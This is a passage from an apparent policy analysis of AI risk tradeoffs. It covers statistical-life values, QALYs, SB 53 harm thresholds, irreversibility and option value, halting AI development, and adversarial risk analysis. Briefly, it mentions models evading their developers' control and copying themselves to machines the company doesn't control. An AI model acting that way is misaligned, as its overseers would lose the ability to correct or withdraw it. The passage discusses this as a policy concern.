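There are other ways to explain the official's judgments. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument doesn't distinguish incomparability from vagueness. "Better than" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that in close cases it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that Halt is better. The official may also be wrong in step 1, if one option is better and the official hasn't recognized it. Step 3 assumes that rankings carry over from one pair of options to the next, and someone convinced that any two options can be ranked could reject that assumption instead.

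The argument therefore leaves open whether the harms are incomparable, but it shows that a reasonable, well-informed person's judgments may not fit a scale on which every option has one exact value. That is a problem for the rule of maximizing ΔTR − ΔCR, because subtraction requires such a scale.

The government may still be able to choose sensibly. Raz thought that incommensurable options are common and that a choice between them can still be rationally justified, as Boot (2017) points out. But officials would have to keep track of their earlier choices. Otherwise, a ministry drafting the policy could replace Continue-plus with Halt, and later replace Halt with Continue, without ever choosing an option it thought worse than the one it gave up. It would end with a plan that saves 100 fewer people than its original plan.

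### How regulators build a common scale

Regulators usually convert harms into money or years of health. The *value of a statistical life* is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists estimate this value from surveys and from the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs. US agencies use values somewhat above $10 million.

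The best argument for using such a value is consistency. If one safety rule costs $1 million per life saved and another costs $100 million, moving $100 million from the second rule to the first loses one life and saves a hundred. But the value doesn't vary with how people die, although Wiener's survey on accidents and cancer showed that many people care about this. It also depends on income, because richer people can pay more for safety. Agencies hide this dependence when they apply one national average to everyone. And the value holds only for small risks, since people who would accept $100 to run a one-in-100,000 risk of death would not accept $10 million to be killed.

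A *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, measures health instead of money. A year in full health counts as 1 and death counts as 0. To place an illness between them, researchers may ask how many healthy years people would accept in exchange for ten years with the illness. If the answer is eight, a year with the illness counts as 0.8, and a treatment that adds five such years produces four QALYs. The scale distinguishes a death at 20 from a death at 90. It covers only health, and it assigns less value to extending a disabled person's life than a healthy person's. Since 2010, US law has barred Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, from using QALYs as a cutoff for coverage.

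Switching from deaths to years changes the answer for the one-year halt. The earlier break-even point of 0.75 percentage points compared 62 million deaths from delay with 8.3 billion deaths from extinction. Suppose that each patient who dies because of the delay loses ten healthy years, while the average person alive today has forty left. The halt then breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

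(62 million × 10) ÷ (8.3 billion × 40) ≈ 0.0019, or 0.19 percentage points.

That is a quarter of the earlier figure, and the facts about AI are the same in both calculations.

Extinction is hard to measure in either dollars or QALYs. At $10 million a life, lowering everyone's risk of death by 0.75 percentage points would be worth $75,000 per person. That is about five times the world's yearly output per person. Most people couldn't pay that much, so the figure can't describe what they would pay. QALYs avoid this problem, but they count only the years that individuals lose and leave out the end of the families, languages and institutions that people expected to outlive them. An analyst who uses QALYs must also decide whether future people count.

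A health scale barely captures the loss of self-government. A permanent dictatorship with excellent hospitals might not reduce people's quality-adjusted life years. Economists could ask people what they would pay to keep the right to vote, but the answers would depend on wealth, and many people would refuse to name a price for something they think every citizen should have equally.

Both scales add up deaths, so they treat 100,000 patients who die in different hospitals the same as the 100,000 residents of a city who all die in one day. Some people think the loss of the city is greater because a community dies with its members. Others think that only the loss to each victim should count, and that this loss is the same in both cases. An analyst who adds up the deaths adopts the second view, perhaps without noticing.

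Neither total shows who bears the harm or whether they agreed to it. Workers who take higher pay for a dangerous job have some choice, and estimates of the value of a statistical life rely on such choices. Most people exposed to a catastrophe from a frontier model have no choice and get no extra pay. But patients waiting for a medicine didn't agree to a halt either, so lack of consent counts against both options and can't decide between them. Nobody can compensate the dead, and citizens who had permanently lost control of their government couldn't force it to compensate them. This rules out a defense economists sometimes give for a policy, that the winners could compensate the losers. An analyst could give extra weight to harms that fall on poor people or on people who never consented, but those weights can't be derived from data.

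### Deaths and dollars in the law

California's SB 53 uses casualties and property losses to define which AI risks are catastrophic. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage such risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the law's text, which counts a risk as catastrophic if it is "foreseeable and material" and a frontier model could contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property losses. The definition also requires that the model contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

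The definition has the same flaws as the scales. It puts human extinction and 51 serious injuries in one category. It would exclude a model that helped officials rig every future election if nobody was hurt and no property was lost. It would also exclude a model whose bad medical advice killed thousands of patients one at a time.

The law sets separate thresholds for casualties and property damage, joined by "or", and leaves the exchange rate between them open. Dividing $1 billion by 50 people gives $20 million per person, but this is not a price on life, because the law never adds the two harms together. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million in property would meet neither threshold, although by almost any exchange rate it is worse than 51 serious injuries, which would meet the casualty threshold.

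The numbers came from legislative bargaining. California's SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people in an earlier version, according to a California Assembly analysis, and later lowered it to more than 50. New York made the same change to its RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both states kept the dollar figure at $1 billion, so the implied amount per person doubled. California will review its definitions of covered models and developers every year from 2027, but it isn't required to review the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The European Union's list of harms is broader and includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

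In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had shown members of Congress a draft bill that used California's harm thresholds. According to the summary of that report in Tech Times' *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm above either threshold. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

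Critics accused Anthropic of deciding how many deaths were acceptable and putting a price on human life. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quotes a widely shared post complaining that Anthropic could kill 49 people before anyone could legally stop it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the threshold came directly from California law and did not change companies' liability or the government's other powers. He added that it was probably time to re-evaluate the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces Cimino's statement and answers that the thresholds had always been a compromise between worried people who wanted them lower and companies that wanted them higher.

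The complaint about 49 deaths is mistaken about punishment, since the company would still be liable for them, but it is stronger as a complaint about prevention. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft would also keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. California's threshold determines which risks a company must assess and disclose. The draft's threshold would determine when the government may intervene, and a number that is reasonable for disclosure can be much too high for that purpose.

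The word "imminent" may exclude more risks than either number does. A judge might not call a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model eventually kills everyone imminent, even though the expected death toll is 8.3 million, but a near-certain attack next week that would injure 51 people would qualify.

According to Hashim, the draft would also require the judge to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that it had no matching requirement to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The Commerce Department would have to prove the target risk to get a hearing, but after that the draft would explicitly list only the countervailing risks for the judge to weigh. Rascoff and Revesz found the same imbalance in older risk tradeoff studies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety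 bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft.

### Whether a single number hides the choice

Critics accuse risk-risk analysis of *false commensurability*, which means forcing unlike harms into one number and so hiding ethical decisions inside a calculation. McLaren has made this charge about solar geoengineering. The one-year halt partly supports it. An official who publishes only the break-even point of 0.19 percentage points has decided that an old person's death counts for less than a young person's, and readers who see only the result cannot object to that decision.

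One reply is that every choice implies a tradeoff, whether or not anybody writes it down. If the government adopts the halt at a cost of 100,000 lives to lower the chance of permanent authoritarian rule by 0.1 percentage points, it acts as if such rule were at least as bad as

100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million deaths.

Calculating this figure is useful because officials who find it absurd may want to reconsider. But it is only a lower bound, and it describes what the government did without justifying it. The decision may not even reflect a stable exchange rate, since the official in the small-improvement argument could reasonably choose either Halt or Continue, and each choice would imply a different bound.

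Analysts can also keep the harms separate. The table adds a third option, a halt that exempts models built only for medical research. Its figures are also hypothetical.

| | Continue | Full halt | Halt with medical exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deaths from delayed medicine** | 0 | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| **Cut in the chance of permanent authoritarian rule** | none | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| **Lost income** | none | $300 billion | $250 billion |

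The halt with an exemption results in fewer deaths than the full halt, costs less money, and protects self-government equally well. The government can therefore reject the full halt without deciding what a life or a democracy is worth. This comparison can't settle the choice between the exemption and Continue, because each is better on at least one row. Readers of a table must also weigh the rows themselves, and may do it carelessly, and its designer can make one concern look larger by splitting it into several rows. Still, readers can see the trade-offs in a table, which a single total would hide.

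The government also doesn't need an exact exchange rate if every rate that somebody is prepared to defend gives the same answer. Suppose the least worried members of a parliament think permanent authoritarian rule is as bad as 10 million deaths, and the most worried think it is as bad as 1 billion. Cutting the risk of it by 0.1 percentage points is then worth between 10,000 and 1 million lives. Leaving lost income aside, every member should support a halt that causes 5,000 deaths and oppose one that causes 2 million. The halt with a medical exemption causes 30,000, which is within the range. More precise estimates of the death toll won't settle that case unless they fall outside the range, so the members will have to argue about what self-government is worth and then vote.

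## Irreversibility: the value of waiting and the cost of waiting too long

A parliament can usually reverse a bad decision, but it can't always reverse the effects. It can't undo a catastrophe that nobody survived or bring back patients who died while a medicine was delayed. A mistaken ban is reversible in principle, but later parliaments may be unwilling to repeal it. How long it makes sense to wait depends partly on how permanent each of these losses would be.

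### Degrees of irreversibility

Regulators need to treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, because every loss is irreversible in the literal sense that nobody can go back in time. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of an oil project in Alaska that starts five years late, so people never get that oil when they would have had it. A choice is more irreversible the more it would cost to undo, the longer that would take and the less it would restore. The owner of an idle data center can switch it on again next week. Reopening a chip factory is harder, since its engineers will have found other jobs, and nobody can reverse human extinction.

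Severity is separate from irreversibility. A financial crash can ruin millions of people and be over in ten years, whereas a rare beetle's extinction is permanent and may harm nobody. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) therefore proposes two principles. If a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. If the worst case is catastrophic, they should take special precautions against it, partly because people underestimate the expected harm from enormous losses. A disaster caused by a frontier model could fall under both principles, but only the first depends on learning more in the meantime.

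Environmentalists may also call a harm irreversible because nothing could replace what people would lose. Sunstein traces this second conception to environmental ethics and thinks it fits the extinction of a species better than climate change. This conception doesn't point to any particular policy. The permanent loss of self-government is also irreversible in this sense, and it raises the same problem of weighing unlike harms whether or not anyone expects to learn more, whereas option value is largely a matter of arithmetic.

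### When one loss ends the series

Suppose that releasing a new AI system brings a gain of 10 if the system is safe and a loss of 100 if it isn't, and that the chance of harm is 8 percent. The average result is

0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2.

A government that can absorb each loss and carry on will come out ahead if it approves enough such systems. But if the first unsafe system kills everyone, there are no later gains to make up for the loss. If each release has a 92 percent chance of being safe, the chance that twenty in a row are safe is 0.92²⁰, or about 19 percent. In the other 81 percent of cases, the series ends at the first unsafe release.

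The record of past releases is also misleading. If a failure would kill everyone, anyone alive after twenty releases has seen no failures, whatever the true risk was. Airline accident rates don't have this problem, because people who weren't on the plane can record the crash.

An analyst can still calculate an expected value for a single release, but the loss must include any future gains that a failure would destroy. If those gains are worth F, the release is worth 1.2 − 0.08F, which is negative once F exceeds 15. An analyst who took the loss figure of 100 from ordinary accidents, which don't destroy future gains, would leave F out.

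### The value of waiting

Even when a loss doesn't end the series, a positive average may not justify an irreversible step. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers a planner who can develop a piece of wild land now or later. Development is permanent, and the planner will later learn how much people value the land in its natural state. Planners who replace the uncertain future with its average will develop too readily, because they overlook that leaving the land alone keeps both choices open. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) independently reached a similar conclusion. The extra value of keeping a choice open in order to learn is called *quasi-option value*. An OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis lists its three ingredients as uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather information.

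The AI release has all three if the developer can wait, at a cost of 2, and find out whether the system is safe.

| | Safe (92%) | Unsafe (8%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release now** | 10 | −100 | 1.2 |
| **Wait, learn the truth, then decide** | 8 | −2 | 7.2 |
| **Wait, learn nothing, release anyway** | 8 | −102 | −0.8 |

Releasing now looks acceptable by itself because its value, 1.2, is positive, but waiting and learning is worth 7.2, which is 6 more. The quasi-option value is what learning adds for a developer who waits, 7.2 − (−0.8) = 8. This equals the expected loss that the developer avoids, 8 percent of 100. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of the information to the whole decision, which is only 6 here because a developer who expected to learn nothing would release at once and gain 1.2.

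Real tests miss some unsafe systems. If a test catches a share s of all unsafe systems and never rejects a safe one, waiting is worth −0.8 + 8s, which is better than immediate release whenever s is above a quarter. A fairly poor test can therefore justify waiting, but if the delay itself reduced the payoff by more than 8, even a perfect test would not.

Waiting may also close the opportunity for good. Call the chance of this q, and suppose that the developer then gets nothing and still pays the 2. Waiting remains the better choice as long as

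9.2 × (1 − q) − 2 > 1.2, so q < 65 percent.

That seems to leave plenty of room for error, but the threshold depends on the stakes. With a chance of harm p, a loss L, a gain G and a cost of waiting c, the condition is

q < (pL − c) ÷ ((1 − p)G).

If a safe system would bring a gain of 100 instead of 10, the threshold falls from 65 percent to 6.5 percent. So people who expect AI to end poverty and most disease have reason to worry about a permanent stop even if they think one is unlikely.

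### When learning doesn't favor caution

Arrow and Fisher's result depends on information arriving with time, whether or not anybody develops the land, an assumption Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*. That is only partly true of AI. During a one-year halt, researchers could study existing models and improve their tests for deception, but they couldn't examine a model that nobody had trained. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, expects the most important answers to come too late. If the answers come only from building the dangerous system, the government learns none of them by waiting a year, and waiting is worth −0.8.

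A small release may provide information that waiting never would, and models of how fast to adopt AI while learning start from this possibility. In a later article, Hanemann also cautions that some conclusions about option value change when a planner can choose any level of development instead of all or nothing.

Expecting better information can even justify fewer precautions today. Larry Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) showed that the prospect of learning more can push today's choice in either direction, depending on how that choice affects what people can do later. Suppose the release is due next year, and the developer must decide now whether to spend 5 on a safeguard that would cut the loss from 100 to 10. If no more evidence is coming, the safeguard is worth buying because it raises the average result from 1.2 to 3.4. If a perfect test will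 arrive before the release date, the developer can skip the safeguard and cancel the release if the system fails the test. That is worth 9.2 on average, compared with 4.2 if the developer also buys the safeguard. For the same reason, a government that expects good tests soon may be right to spend less on emergency protection.

Precautions can be irreversible too. A halt requires inspectors, a register of chips and perhaps a treaty, and no one can recover the money and political effort if the danger turns out to be imaginary. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) examines how quasi-option value relates to the theory of business investment developed by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. In that theory, a firm that can't recover its costs should invest only when it expects more than a small profit. A government deciding whether to build an enforcement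 system is in a similar position.

The economist Charles Sims notes that irreversible environmental damage is a reason for stricter policy, while sunk costs and political inflexibility are reasons for weaker policy, and that the latter often matter more. That comparison comes from environmental problems and may not hold where the damage could include extinction, because the sunk cost of an inspectorate is very small by comparison. For AI, political inflexibility is a more serious worry than sunk costs, because it could turn a short halt into a long one.

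### AI choices that nobody can take back

Publishing a model's weights is the closest real match to the example. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model or retrain it to drop its safeguards. A company can publish private weights at any time, but it can't take back the copies once others have downloaded them. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly online. Waiting hurts outside researchers and small firms, who have to do without the model, but it lets the company still choose whether to publish.

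Deployment is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, at least at first. Withdrawing the model becomes harder as hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on it, and may be impossible if it can copy itself to machines that the company doesn't control. No single decision makes deployment irreversible, so a company may believe it can still withdraw the model when it no longer can.

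Some losses from delay are also irreversible, such as the deaths of patients during the one-year halt, so a rule of avoiding irreversible harm can't by itself settle whether to halt or continue. But deaths from delay add up month by month, and the government can stop adding to them by ending the halt, whereas extinction leaves nobody to correct the mistake. This difference favors some delay, provided the delay reduces the risk of extinction, but the advantage shrinks as the delay goes on.

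Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, estimates how long delay might remain worthwhile. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. The calculation uses the current death rate, about 0.75 percent a year, and an assumed 0.1 percent yearly chance that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war, destroys civilization's future. If safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. The lower figure applies to people who care mainly about humanity's survival, and the higher to those who care mainly about people now alive. Carlsmith thinks research could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

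The calculation assumes a perfectly enforced halt with no side effects except delay. As with the break-even point for the one-year halt, the result depends on how much the risk falls, not on how high it is.

Failing to prepare for a halt can also be irreversible. Carlsmith is more confident about "building the brakes", or creating the ability to stop AI development if stronger evidence of danger appears, than about any particular halt. Sunstein describes a similar attitude to climate change as "act, then learn". The ability to stop may not last. Training the most capable models currently requires huge numbers of chips from a supply chain with few key companies, which makes it comparatively easy to monitor. But Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing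 power could match a leader who had stopped in a little over two years. If governments wait for proof of danger before tracking chips, tracking may no longer give them enough information. Quasi-option value can therefore justify paying for brakes now, even if a government doesn't intend to use them yet.

### Whether a government could lift a halt

A pause in AI development is less attractive if nobody can end it. Bostrom lists a permanent pause among the dangers of pausing AI, and the fear is older than the current debate. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from AI Impacts, includes in a list of objections the question of whether people are supposed to never build powerful AI "and die when the Earth is eaten by the sun".

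*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, presents an economic version of this fear. It argues that AI progress depends on growing investment and on Moore's law, the long-run fall in the price of computing. In its account, investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would break that momentum and investors would be slow to return, probably causing an "AI winter", a long period with little money for the field. The essay concludes that people should accept even a moderate risk of extinction now, because never developing superintelligence would be worse.

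The argument supports a long delay better than a permanent one. AI went through winters in the 1970s and around 1990, and investors came back both times. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $40 million in twenty years, so restarting would require far less confidence from investors. But on the earlier assumption that AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a twenty-year winter would still lead to about 124 million deaths that AI would have prevented. To break even, the halt that caused it would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.075 points for a one-year delay.

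In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks there is little risk that AI development would not restart for an extremely long time after a pause. Grace compares people who worry about this to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. Grace argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think. Grace also objects that those who worry assume today's society is so much more capable of acting than future societies that keeping the decision in present hands is worth huge sacrifices. Grace admits to possibly missing something.

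The analogy overlooks how a halt can change who holds power. Officials who enforce it may want to keep their jobs and authority, and companies that have moved into other businesses may stop lobbying for its repeal. Future citizens could remember what AI might do for them and still fail to overcome that resistance. Grace's broader claim, that the stakes of too much regulation are minuscule beside those of too little, also relies on the halt being temporary. If the halt became permanent, excessive caution would forfeit everything safe AI would have provided, rather than just some years of benefits.

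Past halts have varied widely in how long they lasted. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules the following February. In 1973 the US government banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise, and the ban was still in force fifty years later. The biologists had laboratories and wanted to get back to work, whereas few companies had much to gain from supersonic airliners. In this respect the one-year halt looks more like the biologists' pause. Existing models would stay in use and keep earning money, so their developers would have the means and the motive to press for a restart.

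Like Grace, Carlsmith doubts that humanity could abstain from building superintelligence forever, but for a more pessimistic reason, which is that enforcement would probably be too leaky. Carlsmith also thinks that deciding never to build it would be "a serious mistake". Leaky enforcement makes a permanent halt less likely, but a long halt could still be dangerous. If secret projects are catching up, a government may have to lift the halt before research has made the next system safe.

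Advocates can also make a halt permanent by accident if they set too strict a condition for ending it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2025) argues against building superintelligence "at minimum until a scientific consensus exists" that people can build it without destroying themselves. Carlsmith warns against such standards because the losses from delay continue while everyone waits for agreement. Given how little four months of debate changed forecasters' minds, the wait could be long. But a government can at least observe whether scientists agree. Carlsmith's alternative is to weigh the gains and losses from each further delay, which requires an estimate of how fast the risk is falling, and the same forecasters would disagree about that too.

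An expiry date avoids some of the difficulty, since the halt then ends unless somebody extends it. Carlsmith suggests such sunset clauses for the institutions that enforce restraint. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes waiting periods of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Such a short wait is unlikely to become a ban, but it gives researchers little time to learn anything.

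Other plans tie the restart to rivals' behavior. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company stop training new models, move its staff to safety research and products instead of firing them, and resume if its pause doesn't persuade others to pause. Lifland wants an immediate pause followed by negotiations with China, and a slow resumption only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race. Keeping the staff together makes it easier to restart, and the attempt would show whether rivals are willing to stop, but it might not show whether the next model is safe. A developer who resumes for fear of a rival, with no better evidence about the model, has accepted the drawbacks of waiting and still faces the original 8 percent risk.

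## Strategic adversaries: why a risk that reacts needs a different analysis

The 8 percent in the release example describes the AI system and stays the same whether or not the government waits. Other risks change because someone watches what the government does and reacts to it.

### Storms, drivers and attackers

Building a sea wall doesn't change the course of a storm, so a town can estimate separately how often storms come and how much damage the wall would prevent.

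Drivers respond to protection, but they aren't trying to defeat it. People whose cars have better brakes may drive faster, trading some of the extra safety for a shorter journey, so the brakes save fewer lives than engineers calculated. Analysts who know how drivers reacted to earlier improvements can allow for this. The parents in the child-seat case responded similarly to the price of a ticket. Insurance can also have this kind of effect. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that US government cover for terrorism losses gives owners of infrastructure less reason to protect it, which may leave more attractive targets.

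A strategic adversary wants protective measures to fail. An attacker who sees guards at one site can go to another, so records of where past attacks happened may stop being useful as soon as the defender acts on them.

### Two sites and one budget

Suppose that 80 percent of past attacks hit the first of two sites and 20 percent hit the second. An attack causes a loss of 100 at the first site and 60 at the second. The defender can afford to protect one site fully, which cuts the loss there by nine tenths. If attacks were like storms, protecting the first site would result in an average loss per attack of

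0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20.

Protecting the second site instead would result in an average loss of 81, so protecting the first appears better. But the attacker sees the guards there and attacks the second site, causing a loss of 60, three times the prediction.

The defender can do better by splitting the budget. Assume that protection works in proportion to effort, so that half the budget cuts a site's loss by 45 percent. If the first site gets a share x, both sites are equally attractive when

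100 × (1 − 0.9x) = 60 × (1 − 0.9(1 − x)).

The solution is x ≈ 0.65, with a loss of about 41 at either site. Moving money in either direction would expose one site to a larger loss.

| Protection | Average loss if attacks follow the old pattern | Loss if the attacker picks the more damaging site |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 92 | 100 |
| **All at the first site** | 20 | 60 |
| **All at the second site** | 81 | 100 |
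| **Split 65 to 35** | 41 | 41 |

With the split, the defender doesn't need to know what the attacker wants, because the loss is the same at both sites. But if attackers keep to their old habits, the loss is twice as large as necessary.

Protection may not increase in proportion to effort, since half a fence may stop nobody. A defender who can't split protection between two sites can still keep the average loss near 41 by fully guarding the first on a randomly chosen 65 percent of days and the second on the rest, as long as attackers can't find out which site is guarded on a given day.

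Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved a more general version of this problem. The best policy against chance concentrates money where it does the most good, while the best policy against a strategist spreads money to limit the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Both differ from the common practice of allocating money proportionally. In the example, dividing the budget in proportion to past average losses, 80 to 12, would leave the second site open to a loss of 53.

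### The argument over terrorism risk

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies had to decide which targets to protect first. Several of their methods relied on the formula

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence,

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that such methods can misdirect money. One problem is that the factors may depend on each other. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that somebody attacks a building this year, and that guards, who would stop any attack, are absent half the time. Multiplying gives a 25 percent chance of a successful attack. But an attacker who waits for the guards to leave always succeeds, so the real chance is 50 percent. Cox and colleagues, whom SecurityInfoWatch's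 *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes, preferred models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each defense and then chooses among the defenses.

In the same year, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism assessment, which ranked 28 disease agents by risk. The assessment used event trees, diagrams that trace an attack from a group's decision to attack, through a series of branching events, to the resulting harm. Experts assigned a probability to each branch, including the terrorists' choices of target and pathogen. The committee's report, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, objected that the assessment treated these choices as random events whose probabilities did not depend on how much damage the attack would cause, although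 terrorists choose targets largely based on the damage they expect to cause.

In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) used the 2001 attacks as an illustration. They argued that experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its using airplanes, and that multiplying the two would have made the threat look insignificant. This is a little unfair to the experts, because thousands of plots can add up to a large risk even if each one is unlikely. The more serious mistake is to spread probability over plots without asking which one a terrorist would prefer. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plots, of which 999 would kill ten people each and one would kill 3,000. Experts who consider them equally likely expect about 13 deaths from an attack, but a group that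 searches for the deadliest plot and finds it will kill 3,000.

The committee suggested three kinds of model that calculate the terrorists' choices instead of asking experts to guess them. One keeps the event tree but has terrorists choose the most damaging branch at each of their decisions. In another, the government first makes investments that terrorists can see, such as buying 100 million doses of an anthrax vaccine. The terrorists then choose the attack that would do the most damage despite those investments, and the government finally uses what it bought to limit the harm. The third is a game-theory model in which the consequences vary at random. The committee conceded that preparing for the worst possible attack is very conservative. It also recommended exercises in which people play the terrorists, which are cheap and expose weaknesses but don't show how to divide a budget.

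Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended the older methods in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that no single method was likely to be enough, but that expected losses were still a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. In a passage Brown and Cox quote, they added that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that there is "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorism and natural hazards. An expert can use probabilities to express uncertainty about the next terrorist target as well as the next earthquake.

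A defender can have a degree of belief about what an enemy will do, as Ezell and colleagues argue, but that belief should change with the defense. An expert might reasonably expect 80 percent of attacks to hit the first site while it is unguarded and only 10 percent once guards arrive. An event tree that uses 80 percent in both cases gives the wrong answer, however carefully the expert estimated it.

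Brown and Cox replied with examples in which the defender's analysis changes the risk. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker learns the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail. That leaves the middle one, so the ranking is wrong. In another, an attacker who doesn't know what will work tries whatever the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then come true, even one drawn at random.

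Keeping the analysis secret doesn't remove the problem, because attackers do research of their own. Suppose attack A has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, attack B has a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of them by 900,000 or the deaths from both by 800,000. B looks like the attacker's better bet, so the defender might concentrate on it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40 percent chance that the answer is no and the attacker turns to A. Concentrating on B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while covering both saves

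0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

Even a long record of attacks can mislead a defender. In another of Brown and Cox's invented cases, 46 percent of past type A attacks succeeded but only 11 percent of type B attacks did, so a defender would naturally strengthen defenses against A. But elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks, and ordinary attackers carried out nearly all of the B attacks. Both groups succeeded more often with B than with A, elite attackers 91 percent of the time rather than 50, and ordinary attackers 10 percent rather than 5. If the new defenses push everyone from A to B, the overall success rate rises from 29 to 49 percent.

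Ezell objected that such toy examples didn't prove that the critics' methods would work on real problems. That is true, but one counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that attackers need no special treatment. We can't tell from the examples how large the error usually is, because that depends on how closely real attackers watch and how easily they can change their plans.

### Modeling the opponent

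In 2009 David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed *adversarial risk analysis*, a method for estimating how an opponent will respond. Game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, which is unrealistic when terrorists hide theirs. Conventional risk analysis doesn't need that assumption, but, as *Insider threat modeling* (2019) points out, it can't represent an opponent's strategic thinking. In adversarial risk analysis, the analyst advises only one side and treats the other's aims and beliefs as uncertain.

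If the attacker sees the defense before choosing, the procedure that Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) describe in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* works as follows:

1. The defender lists both sides' options, estimates the possible results of each combination and decides how bad each result would be.
2. The defender describes the attacker's aims and beliefs, using a range of possible values, with probabilities, for anything uncertain.
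3. A computer draws one possible attacker from these ranges and finds that attacker's best response to each defense. It repeats this thousands of times. The share of simulated attackers who choose attack a against defense d is an estimate of p(a | d), the probability of a given d.
4. The defender chooses the defense with the lowest expected loss, Σ p(a | d) × L(d, a), where L(d, a) is the average loss from attack a against defense d and the sum covers all the attacks.

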